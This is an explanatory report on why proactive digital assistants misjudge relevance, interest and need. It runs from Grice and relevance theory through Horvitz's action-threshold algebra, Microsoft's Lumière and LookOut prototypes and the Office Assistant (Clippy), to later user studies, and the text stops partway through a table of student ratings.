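# Why digital assistants fail when they misjudge what is relevant, interesting or needed, from Clippy to 2026

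## What an assistant has to judge before it offers help

A digital assistant is a program that helps a person do things with a computer, a phone or another device. Some assistants wait for a request. Others also offer help that nobody asked for, or simply provide it, which researchers call unrequested or proactive help. The best-known example is still Microsoft's Office Assistant of the late 1990s, the animated paperclip nicknamed Clippy. Voice assistants on phones and speakers have made such offers too, as have the assistants of 2026 that run in the background all day.

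People who find this kind of help annoying may be complaining about different faults. The offer may have been unrelated to their work, or it may have been related but about something they didn't care about or could have done alone. It is useful to distinguish these faults because fixing one does not fix the others.

### Relevance, interest and necessity

In this report, an offer is relevant if it bears on the active topic, meaning the task or subject that has the person's attention at that moment. It is interesting if this person cares about it, whether or not it is relevant. It is necessary if the person would be worse off without it, given what they already know and can do. This is a weaker sense of "necessary" than the usual one, because help that saves two minutes counts if the person could not easily have saved that time alone.

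Ana is roasting lamb for friends. A tablet on her kitchen counter runs an assistant with access to the recipe, her calendar and the oven settings. While she stirs the gravy, which is starting to burn, the assistant announces that registration closes tonight for the half-marathon she has been training for. She cares about the race and needs the reminder because she had forgotten the date, but it isn't relevant to the gravy. If the assistant had instead suggested an oven setting that cooks the roast on slightly less electricity, the suggestion would have been relevant. She would also have needed it, since she doesn't know the setting and will pay a little more without it, but saving a few cents doesn't interest her this evening. If it had offered the roasting time per kilo, that would have been relevant and interesting, because she loves talking about roasting times, but she wouldn't have needed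 it because she has cooked lamb every Easter for twenty years and knows the figure by heart.

The assistant only had to delay the reminder until the gravy was done. To improve the other two offers, it needed a better user model, which is a stored or inferred picture of the person's goals, skills and preferences. That is harder to get, because a program can read the recipe on the screen, but the recipe doesn't show what the person has learned from twenty Easters of cooking.

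Interest and necessity are sometimes hard to separate, because people can be indifferent to something they need simply because they don't know why it matters. A person who shrugs at a warning about a worn gas hose may care a good deal after learning what a leak can do.

### Where the distinction comes from

Philosophers of language studied this problem in conversation long before digital assistants existed. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), H. P. Grice treated talk as a cooperative effort in which each party expects the other's contribution to fit the purpose and stage of the exchange. He divided that expectation into maxims. Under the maxims of quantity, a speaker should be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant."

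Grice illustrated both with examples of people helping rather than talking. If I am mending a car and need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. If I am mixing a cake, I do not expect a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be welcome later. The oven cloth is the more instructive example because it suits the task but comes at the wrong stage. An assistant that speaks up unasked is in the position of the passer-by in another of Grice's examples, where a motorist struggling with a stranded car has some expectation that a passer-by will offer help. Once the passer-by is tinkering under the hood, the motorist's expectations become much stronger and more specific.

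Grice's maxim of relation corresponds fairly well to relevance as defined above, and his maxim of quantity is close to necessity, but no maxim corresponds to interest. He suspected that the demand for relevance might already cover the ban on saying too much. He also found it "exceedingly difficult" to say what kinds of relevance there are, how they shift during a conversation, and how people legitimately change the subject. A program that has to work out the active topic faces all of these problems.

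In *Relevance Theory* (2004), Deirdre Wilson and Dan Sperber call information relevant to someone when it combines with what they already have in mind to yield conclusions that matter to them. Its relevance rises with the size of that effect and falls with the effort needed to reach those conclusions. News that a train is half an hour late is more relevant than news that it is one minute late, because the longer delay may force someone to rearrange their day. In another example, Mary, who is allergic to chicken, rings her host to ask about dinner. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat" because she can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than a logically equivalent answer that makes her do arithmetic first, because it takes less effort to understand.

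This notion of relevance is broader than the one the example of Ana's kitchen required. "Conclusions that matter" covers interest, and it also covers most of necessity, since a roasting time that Ana knows by heart would have almost no effect on her. Wilson and Sperber add that anyone who deliberately claims attention, by speaking or by waving an empty glass, leads the audience to presume that the message will be worth the effort of processing it. If that carries over from people to software, a useless pop-up wastes the second it takes to close and also disappoints the user, who presumed it would be worth reading. An unwanted offer therefore uses up patience as well as time and attention.

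Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, drew a similar distinction between topical relevance and utility. A document is topically relevant if its subject matches the subject of the query, and it has utility if it helps the searcher get something done. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to a 1971 paper by William Cooper and explains that topic matching still dominated the field for decades because annotators can easily label a topical match, whereas usefulness depends on the person and the situation and is hard to observe. *Psychological relevance and information science* (Harter, 1992) brought Sperber and Wilson's idea into the same field.

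Cole, Bierig, Gwizdka and colleagues (2009), in *Usefulness as the criterion for evaluation of interactive information retrieval*, proposed judging search systems by usefulness throughout. In their example, a man choosing a hybrid car finds a page about one model, likes it and shortlists the car. He then reads about a second model that is better in every respect and strikes the first one off. The page about the first car was on topic and moved him forward at the time, but it did little to help him choose a car. Cole and colleagues would still count topical matches when the immediate aim is to collect documents on a topic, but they would also ask what each step contributed to the whole task.

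An assistant that checked its offers to Ana only for topic would reject the half-marathon reminder but let through the electricity tip and the roasting time, which are bad offers of two other kinds.

### Two errors that trade against each other

An assistant can speak when the person doesn't want help, which is a false alarm, or stay silent when the person needs it, which is a miss. Suppose it scores each moment for how likely the person is to want help, and speaks whenever the score passes a cut-off. Moments when people want help score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of moments when people don't. Raising the cut-off prevents false alarms but also some offers that people would have welcomed, and lowering it brings both back. To reduce both errors together, the assistant needs better evidence, so that the two groups of scores overlap less.

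*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models miss moments that call for help and how often their offers are false alarms. The models were tested on ProactiveBench, whose test set has 233 recorded stretches of coding, writing and daily life. At each step, a model either offers help or stays silent. A vote among three language models decided which moments called for help, and it agreed with a panel of human volunteers on 89% of a sample, so the results are approximate. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, caught 98% of the moments that called for help, but 52% of its offers were false alarms. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, showed the expected trade-off, with false alarms down to 27% of offers but only 74% of the moments caught. Training Qwen3-8B to estimate the person's need, and separately the chance that the person would accept help, improved both figures, to 99% of moments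 caught and 23% false alarms.

### The action threshold

The right cut-off depends on how much harm each error does. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked this out in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), using LookOut, a prototype that offered to schedule meetings mentioned in e-mail. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program may take the lead. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems that act without being asked, still calls this line of work "the sharpest early statement" of the problem.

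There are four possible outcomes: the person wants the help or does not, and the program acts or does not. Horvitz assigns a value to each and compares the averages. The algebra gets shorter if silence serves as the baseline. Let B be what the person gains when the program gives wanted help instead of staying silent, and C what the person loses when it gives unwanted help instead of staying silent. If p is the probability that the person wants help, then acting beats silence on average by

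pB − (1 − p)C.

This is positive when pB is larger than (1 − p)C. Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + C) > C, and so the program should act only if

p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of B to C. It is 0.5 when B and C are equal, and 0.9 when unwanted help does nine times as much harm as wanted help does good.

The threshold also depends on circumstances. It rises when the person is deep in another task, because an unwanted action is then more disruptive. It falls on a large screen, where an unneeded calendar window covers nothing important. Horvitz also expects it to fall when the person is in a hurry, because going without wanted help then does more harm. But a person in a hurry also has less patience for interruptions, and the formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

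The program can often ask before it acts. An unwanted question does less damage than an unwanted action, but when the person wants help, asking is less useful than simply doing the job, because the person has to read the question and answer it. Suppose, using invented values, that silence is worth 0, acting is worth +10 if the person wants the help and −30 if not, and asking is worth +7 if the person wants the help and −3 if not. If p is the probability that the person wants the help, the average value is 40p − 30 for acting and 10p − 3 for asking.

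| Probability that help is wanted | Silence | Asking | Acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −2.5 | −28 | silence |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | −18 | silence and asking tie |
| 0.50 | 0 | 2 | −10 | asking |
| 0.75 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | asking |
| 0.90 | 0 | 6 | 6 | asking and acting tie |
| 0.95 | 0 | 6.5 | 8 | acting |

Asking is better than silence when 10p − 3 is greater than 0, which means p is above 0.3. Acting is better than asking when 40p − 30 is greater than 10p − 3, which means p is above 0.9. So the program should stay silent below 0.3, ask between 0.3 and 0.9, and act above 0.9. If it couldn't ask, the threshold for acting would be 30/40, or 0.75. Between 0.75 and 0.9, acting is better than silence, but asking is better than both.

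Medicine had a version of this much earlier. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, order a test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recent systems, extends the argument to any number of candidate actions. The average value of each action is a straight line when plotted against p, and the best choice at any p is the action with the highest line. Some actions are never the best choice because their lines are never highest. Asking is worth including as an option only if the penalty for an unwanted question is small. If that penalty were 25 instead of 3 in the example, asking would not beat silence until p reached about 0.78, and by then acting would already be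 better than either.

The top row of the table describes a common situation, in which an assistant makes everyone an offer that few people want. If 5% want it, then out of 100 people asked, 5 gain 7 units each, for a total of 35, and 95 lose 3 each, for a total of 285. The net loss is 250 units, or 2.5 per offer. Asking everyone therefore leaves users worse off overall than silence would, even if the question is polite, correct and well worded, and the five who wanted the offer are delighted.

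### Where p comes from, and whose benefit counts

The rule takes p as given, but estimating p is most of the difficulty in practice. For the offer that 5% of people want, the program needs evidence that raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.3 to justify even asking a question. By Bayes' rule, that evidence must be roughly eight times as likely to appear when a person wants the help as when they don't. To justify acting without asking, it must be 171 times as likely. A keyword in a document or a pause in typing is unlikely to be such strong evidence.

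The estimate also has to be calibrated, meaning that when the program puts the probability at 0.9, people want help nine times in ten. Fu and colleagues compared two thresholds using the raw, uncalibrated probabilities of Qwen3-8B. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 caught 92% of the moments that called for help. A threshold derived from how much harm each of the two errors does, which would be the right choice with calibrated probabilities, caught 39%, and a larger share of its offers were false alarms.

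The probability p that help is "wanted" doesn't distinguish between relevance, interest and need, and a person may accept an offer they did not need. Fu and colleagues therefore estimate need and acceptance separately. The less likely the need, the more likely acceptance must be before their program speaks. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed chance to help, the program speaks at a 50% chance of acceptance when the need is certain, but requires 80% when the chance of need is only 25%. When they used acceptance alone, false alarms rose from 23% of offers to 63%. They think this is because people often accept suggestions that are helpful but badly timed.

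Experience does not readily correct a program's estimate of p, either. Tang and colleagues point out that a program records a rejection after a poor suggestion, but when it stays silent, it usually has no record of whether the person needed help. If developers train a program only on acceptances, it will favour moments when people readily accept help, and may pass over people who would have benefited more.

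Horvitz says the program should act only when it expects greater value "for the user", but the same algebra works with anyone's gains and losses. Suppose the offer is a paid subscription, and the company values each acceptance at 40 units and counts each other person's annoyance as a loss of half a unit. Its threshold for asking drops to just over 1%. If the 5% who want the offer all accept, the company gains about 1.5 units per offer by asking everybody, while users still lose 2.5. The program can seem to misjudge what people want even though its estimate of p is accurate, because it is weighing the company's gains and losses instead of the users'.

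Tang and colleagues warn against a milder form of the same substitution. They regard acceptance and engagement, which are easy to count, as evidence to interpret, "not reward proxies that should automatically be maximized". They also exclude permission from the cost-benefit calculation. A program without verified authorization may ask for it but may not act, however large the expected benefit, whereas in Horvitz's formula a large enough B can outweigh any cost.

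## Microsoft's research prototypes and the Office Assistant that shipped

Horvitz worked out his rule for acting and asking after several years of work on a problem at Microsoft. Users of Office, the company's package of word processor, spreadsheet and other programs, had trouble finding the commands they needed, and each new version had more commands. According to Microsoft's *Ye Olde Museum Of Office Past*, Word 97 had 18 toolbars and nearly twice as many commands on its main menus as the previous version.

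Steven Sinofsky, who led the Office 97 design team, writes in *Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a chapter of his online memoir *Hardcore Software*, that customers often requested features Office already had. Microsoft had added printed manuals, tutorials, a tip of the day and wizards, which use a series of dialog boxes to guide a person through a task. Eventually there was so much help that it needed its own overview. People who got stuck went down the hall to the office "guru", a colleague who had taken the time to master the software.

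Sinofsky's team set out to build this guru into Office. A guru understands questions in ordinary language, and knows that someone who wants to print sideways needs the "landscape" setting and that someone who wants to hide "the elephants" in Word means the ¶ marks. A good guru also looks over people's shoulders, works out which step went wrong and judges whether to speak up, which Sinofsky says is difficult even for a human. Microsoft also hoped an on-screen character would reduce calls to its support centers, GeekWire reports.

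### Microsoft Bob

Microsoft had already sold one product with animated helpers. Bob, released on 31 March 1995 for $99, was a set of programs for people who found computers intimidating, and it covered Windows with drawings of rooms in a house. Users clicked on a notebook to write letters or a checkbook to pay bills, while an animated guide, by default a dog named Rover, gave instructions in a speech balloon. Terry Winograd notes in *Microsoft Bob* that the wording depended on the guide. Hopper the rabbit suggested that the user might want to save a file, while Ruby the parrot squawked that the user had forgotten to. The designers relied on research by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford, who had found that people respond to computers in some of the ways they respond to other people.

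Bob sold about 58,000 copies, according to Technologizer's *The Bob Chronicles* (2010), and Microsoft cancelled it in early 1996. Bill Gates blamed the hardware requirements. Bob needed 8 megabytes of memory, twice what a typical home computer had, so the beginners it was meant for needed an unusually powerful machine. A former product manager thought Microsoft had talked too much about the interface and too little about what Bob did. Nass regarded it as a poor first version of a good idea. *The Bob Chronicles* itself criticizes the characters as grating and infantile, and adds that Windows 95, released five months after Bob, left beginners with less need for such a product.

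None of these explanations involves badly timed help. Bob's guide was always on the screen and led the user through each program, so Bob rarely had to decide whether to offer help. Bob's failure was therefore poor evidence about whether a program could make that decision well.

The Office team decided to keep the normal menus, put the helper beside them, and let people dismiss it. Sinofsky told Salon in *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997) that the last of these was one of the most important lessons of Bob, whose characters could not be turned off. But a helper that sits beside the menus while people work on something else has to determine when to offer help, a problem that Bob had mostly avoided.

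### Experts behind the screen

Researchers at Microsoft had been working on that problem since 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a series of prototypes that estimated what a person was trying to do and whether they would welcome help. The team showed the first prototype, built for Excel, to the Office division in January 1994, more than a year before Bob went on sale.

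The researchers first tested whether people could work out what help a user needed. They ran a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the automated system. They gave participants with different levels of skill a set of Excel tasks and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and occasionally guess how to help. The guesses actually came from Excel experts in another room, who watched a copy of the participant's screen and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor. The experts didn't know what the tasks were, so they had to infer them from mouse movements and typing, as a program would.

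They managed it, but with difficulty. They were usually unsure what the participant wanted and whether a piece of advice was worth giving. Sometimes they recognized the goal only after a period of confusion, with an "Aha!".

Bad advice could mislead both the participants and the expert who gave it. Although participants had heard that the system was experimental, they read its advice carefully and often took it seriously. When the advice was wrong, they would often try the features it described. The expert saw this on the monitor, took it as confirmation and sent more advice of the same kind. For example, a participant might want to widen a column when the expert suggests a way to format a chart. If the participant opens the chart menu to see whether that helps, the expert concludes that the participant is working on a chart.

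Horvitz and colleagues give no figures for how often this happened. If it was common, unwanted help can do much more harm than wasting the second it takes to close a window. It is also a problem for any program that learns from what people do after an offer, because a person may follow a suggestion out of trust in the system without having wanted it. With practice, the experts learned to give advice more sparingly, break it into small steps, and phrase it conditionally, such as "if you are trying to do x, then...".

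### How Lumière combined weak evidence

The sessions also showed the researchers which clues the experts relied on. People who can't find something open one menu after another, scroll through the text or click on parts of the screen where nothing happens. When they are thinking, they pause suddenly or slow down. After an unwanted result, they undo the command or close a dialog box without using it. Some do a task the long way when there is a shortcut. The objects that people select or linger over suggest what they are working on. The document's content is also a clue, but the first prototypes made little use of it because interpreting it would have required modelling a good deal of common sense.

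Excel wasn't built to report any of this, so its developers made a special version that sent out small events, such as a menu opening or a cell being selected. The researchers wrote a language for combining these into larger patterns, with names such as "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". A pattern could require, for example, that certain events occur in a given order, or that no action follow a scroll for a certain number of seconds. The system could also lengthen or shorten those times to suit a person's usual working speed.

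No single pattern proves that someone needs help. A person who pauses may be stuck, or may be talking to someone at the door. Lumière weighed the patterns together in a Bayesian network, a diagram of what influences what, with probabilities for how strong each influence is. In one small example from the paper, a person's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect whether they want help. Wanting help makes them more likely to pause and to search through menus. Distraction also makes people pause. The program works backwards from the pause and the search to the probability that the person wants help.

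In an invented example, people want help at 100 out of 1,000 moments. They pause at 60% of those moments and at 20% of the others, which gives 60 pauses when they want help and 180 when they don't. The probability that a person who pauses wants help is therefore 60 out of 240, or 25%. Now suppose that people have also just searched several menus at half of the moments when they want help but at only 5% of the others, and that searching and pausing are otherwise unrelated. Both signs then occur together at 30 moments when people want help and 9 when they don't, so the probability rises to 30 out of 39, or 77%. With the values in the earlier table, a program should stay silent after a pause alone and ask after both signs.

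If the program could detect that someone had come to the door, the visit would be another explanation for the pause, and the probability that the user wanted help would fall again. The Excel prototype couldn't detect this, but its network included distraction as a possible cause, which limited how much a pause could count as evidence that the user wanted help. The researchers were exploring cameras and gaze tracking as further sources of evidence.

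Evidence also becomes less relevant as people change tasks, since a menu search two minutes ago may have been part of a task the person has finished. For some signs, experts therefore set a horizon, during which the sign kept its full weight, and a rate at which the weight decreased afterwards. They could measure both in seconds or in actions. If a menu search had a horizon of three actions and a half-life of four, it would count fully for three actions, half as much after seven and a quarter as much after eleven.

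From this evidence, Lumière calculated how likely the person was to have each of about 40 Excel problems and, separately, how likely they were to want help at that moment. The first estimate determined what help to offer, so it mainly concerned relevance. The second concerned whether to offer help at all, and came closer to need because the network took the person's competence into account. Lumière kept a lasting profile of the tasks a person had completed and the help topics they had read, and people could also state their own skill level.

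### Words in a question

When a person typed a question, Lumière combined the words with evidence from the person's actions. The part that handled words recognized about 600 terms. Microsoft turned this part into a product first, shipping a much larger version in Office 95 as the Answer Wizard, which ranked help topics for questions in everyday language.

The immediate reason was vocabulary. As Heckerman and Horvitz (1998) explain in *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries*, Excel's help index listed "chart" but not "graph", so people who asked about graphs found nothing. A list of synonyms would have fixed that case, but the same word can point to several different goals. The Answer Wizard therefore relied on estimates of how likely people with each goal were to use each word. To rank the topics, it calculated a score for each one:

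score = p(topic) × p(word | topic) for every known word in the question × [1 − p(word | topic)] for every known word missing from it.

Here p(topic) is how common the goal is, and p(word | topic) is the probability that someone with that goal uses the word. Suppose a person asks how to change the way a graph looks, and that creating a chart and formatting one are equally common goals. If 40% of people with each goal say "graph", that word doesn't help distinguish the two goals. If 20% of those who want to format a chart say "looks", but only 2% of those who want to create one do, formatting scores ten times as high. If we ignore words missing from the question, the probability of formatting is 10/11, or about 91%. The system also assigned a small probability to words that nobody had linked to a topic, so that one unexpected word couldn't rule the topic out.

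"A chart" usually refers to something the person wants to make, and "this chart" to something that already exists. When the researchers also added this distinction to their prototype, it stopped ranking topics about creating objects so high for people who wanted to change existing ones.

Usability specialists estimated the probabilities by hand on a scale from 1 to 13. The model for Word in Office 95 covered more than 1,000 topics and 5,000 terms, with 145,000 links between them. A specialist finished about 40 topics a week, so Word alone was about half a year's work for one person, not counting translation into twelve other languages. For test questions collected from forums, e-mail and laboratory studies, the developers required a good answer among the top five topics at least 99% of the time. In user studies, where people could rephrase a question up to three times, the figure was about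 75%. Heckerman and Horvitz attributed many of the failures to people typing a single vague word instead of asking as they would ask a colleague.

The Answer Wizard had an easier task than an assistant that offers help unprompted. A person who types a question has already shown that they want help and when they want it, so the program only has to judge what is relevant. It still fell short on about one question in four.

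### The volume control

Lumière could also offer help without being asked. When the probability that the person wanted help passed a threshold, it opened a small window with its best guesses. In one example from the paper, the window opens after a person searches through several menus, selects the whole spreadsheet and pauses.

In *Lumiere Project*, an account on his website, Horvitz describes a slider in the window that let people set the action threshold, from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The researchers called it a volume control. It made the threshold much easier to calculate, since Microsoft no longer had to guess how much an interruption would bother each person. People could also reach the slider when a bad offer appeared, which was when they knew best whether they wanted fewer offers.

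The window didn't take over the keyboard, so a person could go on typing. If they ignored the window, "Sorry for the Bother..." appeared in its title bar and it closed by itself. Lumière didn't offer the same help again until its estimate of the most likely problems had changed. It could also hold its suggestions until the end of a session and then recommend reading on the problems it had repeatedly inferred. Ana's assistant could likewise have listed the electricity tip after the guests had left.

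### What Office 97 kept and what it left out

The Office Assistant reached customers in January 1997 as a character in a small window, by default the paperclip, whose official name was Clippit. It answered typed questions, gave tips, and also took over routine messages such as the question whether to save a file. Sinofsky calls this the biggest risk of the whole feature, because it made the character part of ordinary work. Horvitz and colleagues list what happened to Lumière's methods on the way:

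| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | about 40 | up to thousands in each program |
| Lasting profile of the person | yes | no |
| Estimate of competence | yes | no |
| Evidence from actions | combinations of events over time | a few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | combined with evidence from actions | judged by the words alone |
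| Probabilistic decision to step forward | yes, with a threshold set by the user | no |

The prototype modeled a small part of one program in detail, while the Assistant covered nearly everything with what the researchers call "broader but shallower" models. The Assistant still kept some information about the current document and view, and it used recent actions to predict which help topics a person might want. In Bill Gates's *Office Assistant Demonstration* (1996), a transcript from the launch, a Microsoft employee sorts a spreadsheet and clicks on the Assistant, which lists topics about sorting. He then opens the print window and cancels, and the list is still mostly about sorting. After he chooses to print once more, the list is all about printing problems.

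In each case, the topics appeared because he had clicked. Microsoft's *What's New in MS Office 97* said the Assistant anticipates what customers might need help with "before you ask". For the part that came from Lumière, this meant having a list of topics ready when they asked.

Fixed rules produced the Assistant's unrequested offers. Horvitz describes them as "a relatively simple rule-based system" that the Office team put on top of the Bayesian one. Earlier versions of Office had a TipWizard, which pointed out quicker ways to do things. A reviewer for Dr. Dobb's noticed at the time that the Assistant had taken over this function. According to Microsoft's *"Reset My Tips" Doesn't Work as Expected*, a yellow light bulb appeared in the Assistant's window for an ordinary tip, and the text stayed hidden until the person clicked on the bulb. Ignoring the bulb took little effort.

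Other tips could display their text straight away. Microsoft's *How to Turn Off Some of the Office Assistant Tips* lists several patterns that triggered them in Word. Typing a row of plus signs and dashes could bring up a message saying Word could turn it into a table. Dashes under a heading could bring up an offer to replace them with a solid line, and numbered items could bring up an offer of automatic numbering.

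### "It looks like you're writing a letter"

The best-known rule responded to a greeting. When a person typed "Dear Mom," and pressed Enter, the Assistant displayed "It looks like you're writing a letter. Would you like help?" If the person accepted, Word opened the Letter Wizard, a series of choices about the style and parts of a letter. Sinofsky now calls this wizard "incredibly complicated" and says people didn't use most of its options. The wizard also offered to supply the greeting, which the person had already typed.

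The rule was quite a good test of relevance. Someone who types "Dear Mom," and starts a new line is very probably writing a letter. But people begin letters this way whether or not they want help. Suppose 5% of letter writers would like help, and nearly all letter writers, in both groups, type "Dear". Seeing the word then leaves the probability that the writer wants help at about 5%, which is far too low to justify even asking, given the values in the earlier table.

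The signs experts had used in the Wizard of Oz study would have been more informative. Someone who types "Dear Mom," and then opens four menus and undoes two commands is more likely to want help than someone who types it and keeps writing. The rule didn't require the user to search the menus or undo anything. Office 97 also didn't estimate the user's competence, so it couldn't distinguish a secretary who had handled correspondence for thirty years from someone writing a first letter on a computer.

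Sinofsky says the team thought the prompt was acceptable because Word already announced its letter feature in a yellow bar across the top of the screen. The suggestion was old, but now an animated character made it by asking people a question in the middle of their work.

### Two accounts from inside Microsoft

Horvitz and Sinofsky explain the Assistant's failure differently. Horvitz's account is that Office left out the caution his group thought necessary. He writes that they believed unrequested help should come only with the user's approval and in a "careful and conservative manner". When the researchers heard that the character would appear with rule-based tips, they worried that it would distract people. They hoped that later versions would adopt Lumière's method of deciding when to offer help, and its windows that users didn't have to close.

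In Hardcore Software, Sinofsky replies that the technology "proved inadequate at the time". He writes that the Assistant was supposed to work like a guru looking over a person's shoulder, but Office had too many commands, and too many decisions to make at any moment, for the method to be truly helpful. He separately calls the letter prompt "the mistake". He was hurt when Horvitz later told an interviewer that Office should have used more of the research, because he considered the Assistant as much the researchers' work as his own team's.

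The 1998 paper supports Horvitz's account of what Microsoft shipped, stating that Office 97 did not use the probability that a person needed help to decide when to offer it. He and his co-authors had an interest in describing it this way, but the 1997 Salon article is consistent with their description and draws on an interview he gave while Microsoft was still defending the Assistant. In it, Horvitz called the Assistant "very much a first pass", and the article describes its periodic tips as essentially random. Sinofsky doesn't contradict this. He later told Notion, a software company, that Clippy contained some rules and "a lot" of Bayesian mathematics, which fits a product that used the mathematics to rank help topics and the rules to produce tips.

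The letter prompt didn't use Bayesian inference, so weak inference can't have caused it. The number of commands in Office doesn't explain it either, because a rule about one greeting involves only one decision. *Clippy* (Sinofsky and Chen, 2019), a summary of a recorded conversation, offers the simpler explanation that the team went too far with its templates and demonstrations.

The Lumière paper gives Horvitz much less support on whether the prototype's own trigger would have pleased Office customers. The prototype handled about 40 problems in one program, and the paper reports no trial of how often people welcomed its unrequested offers. Some of its findings favour Sinofsky. Human experts were often unsure what people wanted, and the researchers had trouble getting useful events out of Excel even with its developers' cooperation. Modelling thousands of goals in the same depth would have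 been a far larger job, and many computers of the time had little memory to spare for it.

Two former members of the Bob and Assistant teams, commenting on Sinofsky's chapter in Hardcore Software, disagree about what went wrong with the Assistant. One thinks it appeared too easily and that such tools should never interrupt. The other blames the small amount of data the Assistant had.

A later experiment at the University of Toronto came closer to testing the approach. Hui and Boutilier (2006), in *Who's Asking For Help?*, built a Bayesian helper for text editing that also estimated the person's current attitude to being helped. It adapted well in simulations, and they then refined it with data from 45 people. But only four users took part when they compared their four ways of deciding when to help, and they describe the encouraging results as preliminary.

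### LookOut

LookOut, the scheduling prototype that Horvitz used to explain his rule, dealt with a much narrower question than Lumière. Whenever someone opened a message in Outlook, Microsoft's e-mail program, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule a meeting. It used a text classifier, a program that learns from sorted examples which words distinguish one kind of text from another. Horvitz trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them about scheduling.

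Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the person wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for them to check. People could set the two thresholds. They could also turn off automatic help and have a red check mark appear on LookOut's icon whenever it would otherwise have acted, so they could see how good its guesses were before allowing it to interrupt.

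If the person didn't answer a question, LookOut's animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when the person was more likely to want help or showed signs of still thinking.

Even a correct offer can come too early, while the person is still reading. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. The preferred delay rose slowly with message length for short messages, rose faster for medium ones, and levelled off for long ones. LookOut used this curve to time its offers and could fit a new curve to a particular person's habits.

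LookOut could also learn from some of the times it failed to offer help when it was wanted, which programs usually have no record of. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as a new example of one related to scheduling, whether or not it had offered to help. This works because people who want the calendar open it, and the program can record that. A Word user who needs help with a letter but struggles on alone does nothing that shows the need as clearly.

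Horvitz doesn't report how often LookOut guessed correctly, but he designed it so that a wrong guess would do less harm. When a message named a day and time, LookOut filled in a specific appointment. If the wording was vaguer, such as "later in the week", and LookOut couldn't identify a specific time, it opened the calendar to the whole week and let the user choose. A user who wanted the calendar then had the right week open and no wrong appointment to delete.

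## Why users rejected the Office Assistant

The Office Assistant's fixed rules misjudged who needed help, but users had other complaints. *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance* (Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone, 2004) quotes a student who said the Assistant slowed everything down, gave "a bunch of crap advice" and was hard to get rid of. Other people disliked the paperclip as a character, thought it rude, or felt it was interfering with a program they wanted to control themselves. If any one of the faults unrelated to its advice was enough to make people reject the Assistant, they would have rejected it even with better-judged help.

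### People who liked it

Chris Pratley, a Microsoft manager quoted in *Clippy and User Experience* (Kennedy, 2004), said that about half of users responded well to the Assistant. He didn't count this as a success because "a significant chunk" of the other half felt strongly negative. Under the action threshold, pleasing half of users is not enough if the Assistant annoys the other half more than it pleases the first.

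Dennis Kennedy was a fan of the Assistant. When he got stuck, he clicked on the paperclip, typed a question, and nearly always got the answer he needed. He had asked for that help, so his praise is weak evidence about the Assistant's unrequested offers.

A former member of the Office team, commenting on Hardcore Software, remembers visiting an investment bank in San Francisco. The head of information technology was irate because he saw no use for the Assistant, and the extra computing power it needed made each PC more expensive. The support staff all kept it on their screens, as a cat, a dolphin or a robot, and said it made their computers friendlier and more fun. They were interested in the character, whether or not they needed its advice. One of the Georgia Tech students had also switched to the cat, which he said was there "to amuse me, not to help".

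### Swartz's interviews

Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, asked in his 2003 senior thesis whether Clippy's failure was "one of implementation or one of concept". He interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different on-screen helpers. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reports that he concluded it was both. He argued that such helpers should leave people feeling in control and follow human etiquette, and that Clippy did neither.

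Swartz thought the Office Assistant's main fault was its offer to help write letters. A Harvard student told a newspaper that he had "learned how to write letters in grade two". He was objecting that the help was unnecessary rather than irrelevant.

In *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Swartz also found that people's responses to a helper depended on the label they attached to it, whether it looked like a character, and whether it was polite or told jokes. These factors interacted, so people could react differently to the same behaviour depending on what they thought the helper was.

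The interviews suggest that many people were unsure what the Office Assistant was. Swartz, quoted in *About why people hate Clippy* (Nova, 2009), writes that beginners were somewhat confused about its purpose and tended to ask a person for help rather than the computer. Even fairly experienced users thought the Assistant was responsible for things that Word did by itself, such as automatic formatting. Some of the anger at Clippy may therefore have been about other features of Word, and better-timed tips would not have reduced that anger.

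### Unrequested help that people welcomed

Answering Swartz's question about concept and implementation requires testing an assistant that offers unrequested help and does it well. Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko simulated one in *Be Quiet?* (2003). They gave 49 students a text editor that had no menus or mouse and required a key combination for every command. After watching a video about the commands, the students made changes marked on 25 printed pages. One group had a manual, another could ask an animated on-screen face questions aloud, and a third had the same face but also received unrequested suggestions. A person in the next room decided what the face said, a method known as a Wizard of Oz study.

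That person followed strict rules that kept the assistant's suggestions relevant and not repetitive. If a student moved the cursor to the start of a sentence one character at a time, the assistant could mention the command that did it in one step. If a student had just copied some text, it could give the command for pasting. It suggested each of five commands at most once, and never one that the student had already used or asked about.

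The students rated the assistant from 1, for strong agreement with a description, to 9, for strong disagreement:

| Description | With unrequested suggestions | Answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Helped with the task | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Intrusive | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Distracting | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Annoying | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Made suggestions at the right time | 1.7 | – |

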